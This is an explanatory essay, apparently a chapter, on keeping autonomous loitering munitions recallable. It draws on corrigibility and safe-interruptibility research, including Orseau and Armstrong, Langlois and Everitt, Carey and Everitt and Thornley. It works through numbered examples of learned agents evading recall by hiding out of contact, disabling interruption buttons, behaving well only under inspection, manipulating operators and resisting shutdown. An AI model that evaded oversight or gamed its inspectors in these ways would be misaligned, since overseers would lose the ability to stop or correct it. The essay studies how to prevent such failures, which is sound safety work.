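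| What the operator knows | Truck on the open road | Truck in the village |
|---|---|---|
| Residents are still in the village | +3 | −5 |
| The village is a depot | −1 | +5 |

The −5 stands for dead residents, the −1 for a strike on the road that alerts the depot, and the +5 for a truck that blows up among the ammunition.

If the munition always waits, the operator has to decide without knowing where the truck is. The strike is worth −1 on average with residents in the village, so the operator vetoes it. It is worth +2 on average with a depot, so the operator allows it. This policy averages (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 across all four cases.

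The pair can do better if the munition strikes at once when the truck is on the road and waits only when it is in the village. Because the munition doesn't always wait, the operator can infer from a request that the truck is in the village, and allows the strike only if the village is a depot. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, the best the pair can achieve, with the munition bypassing the operator half the time.

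Garber and colleagues also prove that always deferring is optimal if the operator sees everything the munition sees, and that never deferring is optimal if the munition knows everything the operator knows. A live video feed like the Switchblade's therefore gives the munition more reason to obey, as well as helping the operator judge. In the village example, a munition that could report the truck's position would always wait, and the average would rise to 2. The operator sees less than the munition when it carries sensors whose data the link can't transmit, or when the operator watches twenty munitions and sees a summary of each.

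Garber and colleagues show that letting the munition send a short message can make it less willing to wait for approval. In one of their examples, the robot can make any of three observations. With no messages, its best policy is to wait every time, and the human allows the action only in circumstances where it is right whatever the robot has seen. The average payoff is 7.5. With two possible messages, the robot can tell the human which of the two observations with the most harmful errors it has made, and act alone on the third, where errors lose little. The average rises to 9.75. If the robot also waited on the third observation, that observation would have to share one of the two messages, and the human would be less sure what the message meant. (With the payoffs as printed, sharing a message does exactly as well, but cutting the small losses on the third observation by a quarter makes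 acting alone strictly better.) With three messages, the robot can tell the human exactly what it saw, and it goes back to waiting every time.

Giving the operator more information about the wider situation, or giving the munition less, can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues find similar reversals even when the human ignores what the robot's waiting implies, which is probably closer to how a busy operator behaves. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

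In all these cases the bypass raises the payoff that human and machine share, but as Garber and colleagues point out, that payoff may omit things the human cares about. A commander may want a person to make the decision for legal or moral reasons, even when the munition would choose better on average. If the payoff doesn't include that preference, a weapon that maximises it will sometimes bypass the person.

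### Whether anyone could train such a weapon

In the simulator, designers could hide the relevant fact from the munition's policy and show it to a simulated operator. Over 1,000 simulated missions with the original odds, a policy that always strikes earns 900 × 10 − 100 × 40 = 5,000 points, while one that defers to a perfect operator earns 9,000. Ordinary reward maximisation would then favour obedience, even if the policy had no explicit representation of its own uncertainty. However, this is no longer a pure mission-completion reward, because it subtracts points for destroying the wrong truck.

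Until recently, it was doubtful that learning algorithms could find such policies in complicated settings. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses they had in mind. This is an *assistance game*, in which human and machine share a payoff that only the human knows at the start. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly failed. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing, the equivalent of a munition that never attacks.

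The paper's own algorithm learns to predict the goal and the human's next action, then plans with those predictions. Its assistant built 27% of the house and cut the simulated human's actions from 200 to 158. Real participants rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper. It also learned from corrections. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the others.

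In one attempt to get PPO to work, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped a little. They warn in a footnote that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from acting. A score that credits a weapon for its own kills has the same flaw.

One objection follows from Russell's own point that nobody can list everything people care about. Designers who can't write every exception into a score also can't write them all into a simulator that decides which strikes are bad. Defenders answer that the simulator only needs enough varied examples for the policy to learn that a veto predicts a bad outcome, and that the real operator supplies the exceptions nobody foresaw. The Minecraft results give this some support, since the assistant responded to corrections on houses it had never seen in training. But breaking a block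 is very different from calling off an attack, and the study didn't test whether the assistant would accept being stopped.

The simulated operator is the other weak point. Laidlaw and colleagues built their human models from 18 recorded sessions with five people, and found that models which assumed near-optimal play predicted real behaviour badly. Recordings of operators making lethal decisions under pressure are harder to get. But if developers freeze the policy before use, an unrealistic operator might help. If the simulated operator never errs, the policy has no chance to learn that vetoes can be wrong, and it should keep deferring to a tired human whose error rate is past the limit. The drawback is that the human will block some good strikes. A weapon that keeps learning in service would discover these errors.

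A planner built on a language model could show its uncertainty by asking questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) extends assistance games to language-model agents that can ask a user questions before or between actions. Such a planner could ask a commander whether "clear the road" covers a parked ambulance. The method still relies on a fixed model of how the user answers.

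A machine can also become too certain before a person can correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses a robot that infers which of two block shapes a person is building, on the assumption that the person acts as if working alone. If the robot starts with more than two-thirds of its probability on the wrong shape, no move by the person can correct its belief in time, and it completes the wrong structure. The robot stops being correctable because it treats the person's moves as weak evidence. The paper's remedy is to have the robot interpret each move as a deliberate signal, which resolves the confusion in a single step for a certain class of games. A veto is a much clearer signal than placing a block, so a munition should be easier to correct, provided its training leads it to treat the veto as a signal.

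Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another gap, which is that the human in their game is the only source of information about U. A munition can also gather information with its cameras. Suppose it could fly out of contact, take a closer look and decide alone, and that the closer look lets it strike every good target and reject 90% of the bad ones. That is worth 9 − 0.4 = 8.6. Deferring to an operator who blocks every bad strike but also one good strike in ten is worth 8.1. The munition is still uncertain when it leaves, but leaving has a higher expected value than deferring to the operator.

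The buyer's interests may be the hardest obstacle, because more uncertainty than the facts warrant makes a machine easier to correct but less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows when the machine has more actions to choose from. In the strike example, a munition that puts the chance of a good strike below 80% will abort whenever it can't reach its operator, since the expected value of striking is zero at 80% (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0). If the true chance is 90%, each of those aborted missions forgoes 5 points on average. Some armies might accept that loss for the sake of caution, but one that expects heavy jamming would incur it on most flights.

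Other researchers want obedience that does not depend on uncertainty. Utility indifference adjusts the score so that being stopped neither raises nor lowers it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the uncertainty but treats shutdown as an emergency stop, whose value does not depend on the current task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of fixed safety utilities, including a penalty tied to whether the off switch still works, and proves that they secure obedience in a version of the partially observable game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes that framework as lexicographic, meaning that no gain on the task can outweigh the safety terms. A munition with such priorities would accept a veto from an operator who was wrong 90% of the time, and it would accept a forged veto just as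 readily unless something outside the objective checked who had sent it.

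## The case that the learning method decides whether recall is resisted

Researchers who want obedience without relying on uncertainty can instead leave the munition's score alone and change how it learns from a recall. A mission-completion reward trains a munition to evade recall only if the learning method counts the lost points against the earlier decisions that left it open to recall, and some methods don't.

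The idea goes back to Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or, for more reward, carry boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The human only wants to keep the robot dry, but the shutdowns give the robot more incentive to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong's explanation is that the robot has learned the human's intervention as part of the task, when it should have treated the intervention as external.

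### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change of policy. A rule determines when to interrupt the agent, and an interruption policy then determines its actions, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff. Once triggered, an interruption takes hold with probability θ. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, whatever the pattern of interruptions, it eventually chooses the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Such an agent does not learn to prevent or seek interruptions.

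Safe interruptibility can conflict with getting the most reward. Suppose an agent can stay in one place and get 0.9 points a step, or move to a place that gives 1 point a step but where an operator can force it into an action that gives nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8, and moving is worth 2 if nobody interferes. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth no more than 1.75, so an agent that maximises the reward it will actually get stays where nobody interrupts it. A safely interruptible agent moves anyway, because it plans as though there will be no more interruptions, and the scheme depends on this false assumption.

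### How Q-learning and Sarsa treat a replaced action

Q-learning, the method that the Norwegian team used for its vehicle, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, which sets how much each new experience changes the estimate. The "max" term is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in the next state, whether or not the agent then takes that action.

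A closely related method, Sarsa, differs in one term:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

In Sarsa, a′ is the action that really comes next. If an operator has overridden the agent, a′ is the operator's choice.

The earlier munition example illustrates the effect of this difference. A mission that runs to its end earns 80 points on average, operators recall one mission in five, and a detour behind a ridge blocks the recall but loses 3 points. We assume that the recall replaces the munition's "dive" action with "break off", which earns no points, and that there is no discounting.

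| Method | Estimated value of staying in contact | Estimated value of the detour | Route the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 80 | 77 | Stays in contact |
| Sarsa | 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 0 = 64 | 77 | Hides behind the ridge |

Q-learning learns that breaking off is worth 0 points and diving is worth 80. It then values the approach by its best continuation, so recalls don't affect the estimate. Sarsa's estimate is more accurate, since a munition in contact averages 64 points, and this accuracy leads it to evade.

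Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also show that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. The modified version, "Safe Sarsa", draws the next action a′ in its update from the agent's own policy, even when the operator has imposed a different action, so in the example it would again value staying in contact at about 80.

The proof for Q-learning needs a finite set of states and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. Constant interruption would prevent that, so some interruptions have to fail while the agent is learning. Orseau and Armstrong allow one schedule with a failure rate of 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of steps, or about 7% after a million steps. That rate would be unacceptable in a live munition, but a failed recall in a simulator harms no one. Riedl and Harrison object that designers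 have to find a slow enough schedule by experiment. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reply in effect that such slow schedules cover the worst case, an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. They suggest that ordinary use should permit a faster schedule.

If developers train a policy until it is optimal without recalls and add the override afterwards, the policy is already safely interruptible in Orseau and Armstrong's sense. The theorem matters for weapons that are recalled during simulated training or keep learning in service.

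Orseau and Armstrong also address Omohundro's well-known argument. They consider an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic world a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the agent itself. They prove that a slightly modified version of it is safely interruptible in a weaker, averaged sense. Great capability therefore does not by itself produce resistance to being stopped. But the proof concerns an agent that learns as if no more interruptions will come, whereas Omohundro's chess robot predicts that its owner will unplug it.

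### Which objectives ignore an override

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend these results to other learning methods. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that the agent takes whatever action its policy picks. Their "modified-action" version adds a function P(a | π, s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s when its policy is π. The function can represent an operator's override, a safety filter or a damaged actuator. Because it can depend on the whole policy, it can also represent an overseer who inspects the policy before letting the agent act.

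An agent can respond to such an overseer by steering towards states where overrides are rarer, as the munition does behind its ridge. It can also shape its policy so that the overseer has no reason to step in, such as by behaving well only in the scenes an inspector uses as tests. Langlois and Everitt work out which learning objectives reward each response.

| What the method optimises | Example | Steers away from overrides | Shapes its policy to pass inspection |
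|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the best action always follows | Q-learning | No | No |
| Value if its own choices always follow | Safe Sarsa ("Virtual Sarsa") | No | No |
| Value given what really follows | Sarsa ("Empirical Sarsa") | Yes | No |
| Total reward, however it comes about | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |

Sarsa falls in between because it accounts for overrides at later steps but treats the current action as certain to go ahead. Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and favour the ones that score best, regardless of why they scored well. A variant that behaves well only under inspection will therefore survive if it scores higher.

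A learning method can be on-policy without overrides affecting what it learns. *On-policy* methods such as Sarsa learn the value of the behaviour they are following, while *off-policy* methods such as Q-learning can learn about one policy while following another. Researchers had thought this difference determined whether overrides affect learning, but Safe Sarsa is on-policy and is not affected.

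Langlois and Everitt tested the four methods on a task with a flawed reward. The agent chooses to work in a simulation or in reality, but one time in ten it ends up in the other one. It gets 0 points for doing the task as intended in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw adds 1 point in either. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. An agent that chooses reality and never exploits the flaw would average 1.8 points.

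| Method | Where it chooses to work | Conduct in simulation | Conduct in reality | Average score implied by the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

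Each method reached the same result in all 100 of its training runs. The evolution strategy needed far more training than the others, but it found the policy that a weapon's acceptance test would be least likely to catch. Although Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa scored worst, Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

The same split appeared on a test closer to recall, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). An agent walks to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point per step. Its path crosses a tile that, half the time, holds it in place until the episode ends at 100 steps. A button off the direct path disables the tile. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if nothing interrupts the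 agent, while the route via the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. An interrupted run ends at −100, so the direct route averages −29, which is 67 points less than the button route. In Langlois and Everitt's runs, Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy pressed the button, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not.

Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. In another of the gridworlds, drinking a flask of whisky earns the agent a few points but makes most of its later moves random. The methods that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and only those that disabled the switch avoided it. A munition that learned nothing from replaced commands would likewise have no reason to avoid places where jamming or damage corrupts its commands. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can sometimes get both behaviours right by choosing how to record each kind of interference in the training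 data.

### Why a Q-learning agent still disabled its button

Riedl and Harrison's agent learned to disable its button even though it used Q-learning. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only interruptions that replace the learner's actions.

When the simulated human pressed the button, a remote control moved the agent off its blue square. If the table had recorded those moves as the agent's own actions, the agent would have learned that leaving the square loses points, which is true and harmless, and staying put would have kept its full value. The agent disabled the button instead, which suggests that the table assigned the loss to the actions the agent had chosen on the square. Riedl and Harrison describe this mechanism for the weaker version of their remedy, in which the agent comes out of the simulation in a worse position. The update rule passes the lower value back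 to the last state before the jump, and the agent learns that a good position can turn bad and that it can prevent this only by disabling the button.

Leike and colleagues found the same distinction with Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning. Rainbow did not press the button, as the theory predicts, but only after the team changed it to learn from the action the interruption imposed (up) rather than the one Rainbow had proposed (left). The team also switched off a standard feature that learns from several real steps at once, because it would have made Rainbow partly on-policy. A developer who used the published version of Rainbow unchanged might therefore not get the indifference that the theorem seems to imply.

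In the munition example, suppose the algorithm and reward stay the same, but the training log now shows the policy choosing to dive and the episode then ending with no points. One dive in five then appears to fail for no visible reason, so Q-learning values the approach in contact at 64 points and takes the 77-point detour, as Sarsa did.

### What a real recall resembles

Whether a recall counts as a replaced action depends on how engineers build it and how they simulate it.

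| How the recall works | What the training record contains | What Q-learning would be expected to learn |
|---|---|---|
| A separate autopilot steers the munition away, using commands the policy could have given | The autopilot's commands, as the actions taken | Nothing against staying in contact |
| The same autopilot takes over, but the log keeps the policy's own commands | A decision to dive, followed by a turn for home | To avoid contact |
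| The operator destroys the munition in flight, or the simulator stops the run | A decision to dive, followed by the end of the episode | To avoid contact |
| The policy receives the order and has to carry it out | The order as an input, and the policy's response as its action | To ignore the order |

The Switchblade's wave-off could fit the top row, since the munition stops its dive and goes on circling, which a policy could also choose to do. Destroying a Switchblade 300 in the air belongs in the third row. A recall that sends the munition home could fit either row, but simulating the flight home takes many steps that teach the policy nothing about its mission. It is easier to end the episode when the recall arrives, which makes the recall part of the environment rather than something the policy can choose to obey.

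Designers can often correct this easily by marking a recalled episode in the training software as cut short rather than finished. The method then fills in its own estimate of what continuing would have been worth, so the policy would lose nothing from the recall, much as in Riedl and Harrison's simulation. Deleting recalled missions from the training data is riskier, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is likely to introduce its own bias. For example, if operators mostly recall munitions that have lost their target, the remaining data would include few lost targets.

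The theorem does not apply to the bottom row. Orseau and Armstrong treat the interruption mechanism as part of the agent, so the interruption policy takes over with probability θ once a valid signal arrives. If a munition's learned policy has to obey the order by itself, a recall is just another observation, and ignoring it earns more reward than obeying it.

### Where the methods used for drones appear to fall

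Much drone research uses policy-gradient methods instead of Q-learning or Sarsa. These methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely when the reward that followed was better than expected. PPO, the algorithm that mostly failed at building houses in Minecraft, is one of these methods. Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, used it to train small drones to hover in wind, and *Shared Backbone PPO for Multi-UAV Communication Coverage with Connection Preservation* (2026) uses it to control a swarm. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) explains that PPO is on-policy, which means it learns from new flights by the current policy and doesn't use the store of older experience that deep Q-networks draw on.

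No theorem establishes how PPO, a policy-gradient method, responds to recall. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues state that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes makes them so. Their policy-gradient agent, A2C, learned to press the button that disables interruption.

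By inference, PPO would learn to steer away from recall, as Sarsa does. PPO learns from the rewards that actually followed each choice, and the munition's flights behind the ridge earn more on average, so PPO should make that route more likely. It is harder to guess whether PPO would also shape its policy to satisfy an inspector. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, on a three-option task in which the overseer tends to carry out whichever option the policy favours least. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst option and scored 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices between the best and the middle option and scored −0.54, slightly below Q-learning. This is slim evidence that policy-gradient methods are poor at gaming an overseer who reads the policy.

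The closest work on real aircraft tasks is *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026). They used PPO to train a simulated drone to fly through traffic while a supervisor sometimes took over the steering for up to 20 steps. They excluded the actions the policy proposed during a takeover from its training, because the drone had not carried them out. But the critic, the part of PPO that predicts future reward, still learned from the interrupted flights. A decision made before a takeover would therefore still be penalized for the loss the takeover caused, so this masking probably wouldn't stop a munition from learning the detour. The experiment could not show whether the drone would learn evasion, because the takeovers in training came at random times and nothing the drone did could make them rarer.

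Conrad and colleagues studied what happens when the policy gets control back, which matters for a weapon that an operator waves off and then sends in again. Takeovers disturbed their policy's memory of recent events. In about 15% of paired test flights, the drone collided after a takeover but not in the matching flight without one. Long takeovers did the most harm. In 48% of pairs, the flight with a single 20-step takeover failed while the matching flight without one succeeded, compared with about 30% for four takeovers of 5 steps each. Giving the policy a signal when a supervisor had replaced its last action cut the collisions to between 4% and 6%. The signal makes a veto safer to use, but if the policy could influence the supervisor during training, the signal would also make it easier for the policy to learn which situations lead to a veto.

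### Swarms

A munition in a swarm can learn from recalls that its neighbours receive. El Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes the wheel to brake, so both cars slow down and lose reward. He does not brake when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision, so Bob's car learns to tailgate. When there is snow on the road, Adam is then afraid to slow down, even though his override still works. Munitions flying in formation could learn something similar if operators hesitate to wave one off when another is close behind it.

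The original definition of safe interruptibility does not carry over to such groups, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with *dynamic safe interruptibility*, which requires that interruptions leave every agent able to keep exploring and do not affect how any agent updates its estimates from a given state and action.

Q-learning agents meet this standard if each one sees what all the others do and learns values for their combined actions. When a neighbour breaks off, the agent can then attribute the lower reward to the neighbour's action. But the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of agents, and twenty munitions with five possible actions each have about 95 trillion.

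Developers therefore often let each agent learn values only for its own actions, but El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that interruptions can still distort what such agents learn, even with Q-learning. In their counterexample, two agents score a point when they choose the same action, and an operator keeps forcing the second agent to choose differently. Suppose the second agent would match the first one's choice 5% of the time by chance. If interruptions take effect 90% of the time, the match rate falls to 0.5%, and the first agent learns that its action is nearly worthless because it treats the interruptions as part of its environment.

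El Mhamdi and colleagues propose sending every agent a signal at each step showing whether anyone in the group has been interrupted, and discarding the interrupted steps from training. Unlike deleting whole missions, this introduces no bias in their model, because interruptions there change only which actions the agents take. The signal is easy to supply in a simulator, but in the field it would need a radio link among the munitions, which an enemy may be jamming. The method also discards a larger share of the data as the swarm grows. If an operator interrupts each of 20 munitions in 5% of steps, independently of the others, only about 36% of steps are free of interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to later work and warn that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into.

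### Indifference is not assistance

A policy that has learned nothing from recalls has no incentive to block them, but it also has no incentive to keep them possible. Suppose the route behind the ridge were 1 point better than the open route because it was shorter. A safely interruptible munition would take it on every mission and be out of contact each time. For the same reason, it would not save battery power for the flight home or climb to regain a weak signal. Its operator would lose the ability to recall it, just as if it had learned to evade recall.

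*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points to a stronger standard, "shutdown instructability", and notes that how a developer treats interventions matters during training, while only the finished policy matters in deployment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to build override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot tamper with them. These would provide the enforcement that Orseau and Armstrong's theorem assumes, but an override on board the munition works only if the order reaches it.

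Planning as if no interruption will come is also wrong when one is scheduled. If a ceasefire begins at noon, a munition should not start an approach at 11:58 that it cannot finish in time. Orseau and Armstrong raise the problem of scheduled interruptions more generally, where the agent should prepare for the stop without resisting it, and suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

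## Rewards that give credit for obeying a recall

If a munition's own policy has to carry out a recall, no learning method gives it a reason to do so, because the strike earns points and breaking off earns none. The direct remedy is recall credit, a reward that developers would give during simulator training to make up for the mission points the munition loses by obeying a recall. The amount is hard to set, because the munition still scores better by evading recall if the credit is too small, and scores better by being recalled than by finishing its mission if the credit is too large.

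### Why a fixed credit fits only part of a mission

Take the earlier munition, which earns 100 points for destroying its target, faces a 20% chance of recall and can block the signal with a detour that loses 3 points. Let V again be the expected value of a mission that runs to its end, and let R be the recall credit. A policy that stays in contact and obeys earns 0.8V + 0.2R. One that takes the detour earns V − 3. The detour therefore earns more when

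R < V − 3/0.2 = V − 15.

With an 80% chance of success, V is 80, so evading a recall has a higher expected reward than obeying it if the credit is below 65. If the credit is above 80, being recalled has a higher expected reward than carrying on with the mission. Both thresholds change with the chance of success.

| Chance of success | Evasion is profitable if the credit is below | Recall is worth more than the mission if the credit is above |
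|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 50 |
| 80% | 65 | 80 |
| 95% | 80 | 95 |

No fixed credit suits a munition whose chance of success climbs from 50% at launch to 95% in its final dive, because the safe bands for those two chances don't overlap. If the designers choose 70 points, a recall early in the flight is worth 20 points more than continuing, and the munition can gain by provoking one, for example by lining up on doubtful targets until the operator objects. In the final dive, when a recall matters most, as with the civilians on the truck, it is worth 25 points less than continuing. With a one-in-five chance of recall, that is an average loss of 5 points, so the credit is too small and the 3-point detour is worthwhile again.

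The width of the safe band is the number of points the munition loses by evading recall, divided by the chance of recall. If operators recalled only one mission in 25, the band would be 75 points wide, and any credit between 20 and 50 would suit all three rows of the table. But a credit in that range discourages only hiding. Once an order has arrived, recall is certain, so the band is only as wide as the number of points the munition loses by ignoring the order. If that is 3 points, the credit has to lie between 77 and 80. If ignoring the order loses nothing, only a credit of exactly 80 removes the incentive to disobey without creating one to seek recall.

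### Paying exactly what the recall takes away

*Utility indifference* sets the credit for each recall equal to the expected value that the recall takes away. A munition recalled with a 50% chance of success receives 50 points, and one recalled with a 95% chance receives 95. Staying in contact then earns V on average, however often operators recall the munition, while the detour earns V − 3. The munition also gains nothing by provoking a recall. Stuart Armstrong proposed the idea in 2010, and *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses what it achieves.

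Developers can do this calculation in a simulator by saving the state at the moment of recall, letting copies of the munition fly on from there and averaging their scores. With 1,000 copies and an 80% chance of success, the average would typically fall within about 1.3 points of the true value. The credit for recall has to equal the value in that particular state. If every recall earned the 80 points of a typical mission, a munition that had lost its target and had a 10% chance of success would gain an average of 70 points by being recalled.

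Compensation alone only makes obeying as good as carrying on, so the full scheme also changes what earns points once the order arrives. Carey and Everitt's version has one score for the task and another for shutting down, with a correction that makes their expected values equal beforehand. For the munition, the shutdown score could be 0 for breaking off and −200 for carrying on, with destroyed targets no longer counting. With the 80-point correction added, obeying scores 80 and carrying on scores −120. The correction removes the incentive to avoid the order, and the 200-point difference creates an incentive to follow it.

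Whether this keeps a human in control is a separate question. In Carey and Everitt's model, the agent acts, the human decides whether to request a shutdown, and the agent responds. The agent and anything it has set in motion then either shut down or keep going. Carey and Everitt set three conditions for human control.

| Condition | What it requires | How a weapon could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | The agent, and any agents it has created, shut down whenever the human requests it | A planner stops giving orders, but the drones it has already sent fly on |
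| Vigilance | The human requests a shutdown whenever the available evidence makes stopping the better choice | The weapon misleads or distracts an operator, who lets a bad attack continue |
| Caution | Shutting the agent down never does net harm on average | A munition circles above a crowded market, where destroying it would drop debris on people |

Without the third condition, an agent could obey every request and keep the human fully informed, yet avoid shutdown by making it too harmful to request. Carey and Everitt call an agent that meets all three conditions *shutdown instructable*, and prove that its expected value to the human is never negative.

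Utility indifference produces less obedience to recall than its arithmetic suggests. The proof that it works assumes that an agent that pursues its task as if no request will come also leaves the human vigilant and stays able to obey, and that stopping never does net harm. The method itself adds only the decision to obey, and secures it only for requests that actually occur. A munition could obey every recall in training and still ignore one in a situation where no simulated operator had ever sent one.

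The assumption that the system will remain able to obey a recall can easily fail when the planner is a language model. A planner that acts as if no recall will come has no reason to keep its drones recallable. If drones that don't respond to radio commands finish the mission sooner, the planner may choose them. It may then obey a recall itself while the drones continue to attack.

Carey and Everitt also construct a case in which the human does not stay vigilant. An AI system can manipulate its operator, who would prefer a shutdown half the time. Manipulation slightly raises the task score and sometimes stops the operator from requesting a shutdown they would have wanted. The indifferent system manipulates the operator, then follows whatever instruction it gets. The human's average payoff is −¼, compared with 0 if the system had shut down at once. A munition that left civilians out of its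 reports because short reports save time would behave the same way. Its reward would give it no incentive to prevent the recall or to keep the operator informed.

A variant called *causal indifference* partly fixes this problem. The agent learns to do well whether or not a request comes, and to disregard any effect it has on whether one comes. In a simulator, developers could decide each recall by coin toss and deliver every order wherever the munition was, so flying behind a ridge would not block a recall. Conrad and colleagues' drone simulator similarly used randomly timed takeovers. If the shutdown score also rewarded a safe landing, the munition would learn to keep enough battery power for the flight home, and a planner would learn not to launch drones it could not call back. But this method also fails when the operator is manipulated. A coin toss doesn't depend on what the operator knows,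 so the training gives the munition no reason to tell the operator anything.

Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises the task score while requiring obedience, vigilance and caution. If any policy can meet all three requirements, the algorithm's policy will meet them by design. They concede that vigilance and caution depend on what the human values, and that designers who could specify those values completely would have much less need for an agent that takes instructions.

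### Penalties for disobedience

Designers could instead give no points for breaking off and deduct points for disobedience. If carrying on is worth 80 points and the trainers detect it with probability d, a penalty P discourages it only if d × P exceeds 80. The penalty must exceed 80 points if detection is certain, 160 if the trainers catch half the cases, and 800 if they catch one in ten.

A simulator can record whether an order arrived and what the munition did next, so trainers should catch nearly every ignored recall. Hiding from orders is harder to penalise because the munition never receives an order to disobey. Suppose the trainers deduct 200 points for each ignored recall, and ignoring an order otherwise loses nothing.

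| Policy | Average score without the penalty | Average score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in contact and obeys | 64 | 64 |
| Stays in contact and ignores recalls | 80 | 40 |
| Hides behind the ridge | 77 | 77 |

The penalty makes hiding, rather than ignoring orders, the best policy. Disobedience would disappear from the training logs, but operators would be no better able to stop an attack than before. If developers also gave 80 points for obeying, staying in contact would earn 80, more than either hiding or ignoring orders. This is why utility indifference combines compensation with a penalty.

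A penalty could still deter more interference than a calculation of expected reward implies if it taught the system a general aversion to interfering with recall, including by methods the trainers never saw. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, doubts that anyone could rely on this, because "interfering" is a complicated concept and developers can't yet predict a trained system's behaviour well enough to know that the aversion is both general and strong.

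Thorstad is more optimistic about obedience in general and gives the example of a dog that wants to eat something it has found on a walk but, once told to drop it, prefers to drop it. Thorstad expects the same of AI systems that care about what people want. A munition trained only to destroy targets has no such concern, so the reward for obeying a recall would have to create the whole preference for stopping when recalled.

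### Training a weapon to have no preference about when it stops

Thornley's theorems help explain why the credit is so hard to set. The case for evasion relies on the theorem about the shutdown button, which also applies in reverse, so an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button is pressed will act to get it pressed. If a munition loses no points by interfering and has an 80% chance of success, it would evade recall if the credit were 79 points and provoke recall if the credit were 81.

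Another theorem covers agents with *complete* preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes they either prefer one or are indifferent. If such an agent is indifferent between A and B, then anything better than A is also better than B. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long run. In the rest, it prefers one run to the other, and so may have a reason to influence when it shuts down. A fixed credit for obeying a recall has the same weakness, because it can match the value of continuing at only one chance of success.

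The remaining theorem shows that any agent willing to give up some reward now for more later will, in some cases, also give up reward now to influence whether the button is pressed later. The more patient the agent, the more reward it will give up. Designers therefore can't remove the problem with a small penalty for interference unless they also accept a short-sighted agent, and a short-sighted weapon would plan its approach badly.

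Each theorem depends on several assumptions, and a designer can look for one to break. According to Thornley, utility indifference breaks the assumption that an agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has. Thornley's own proposal would break completeness by training an agent to rank runs of the same length by how well they go, but to have no preference between runs of different lengths.

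Under Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent has no preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. This is different from being indifferent. If an agent is indifferent between a short run and a long one, a small bonus for the long run will make it choose the long run, but an agent with no preference between them still has none after the bonus.

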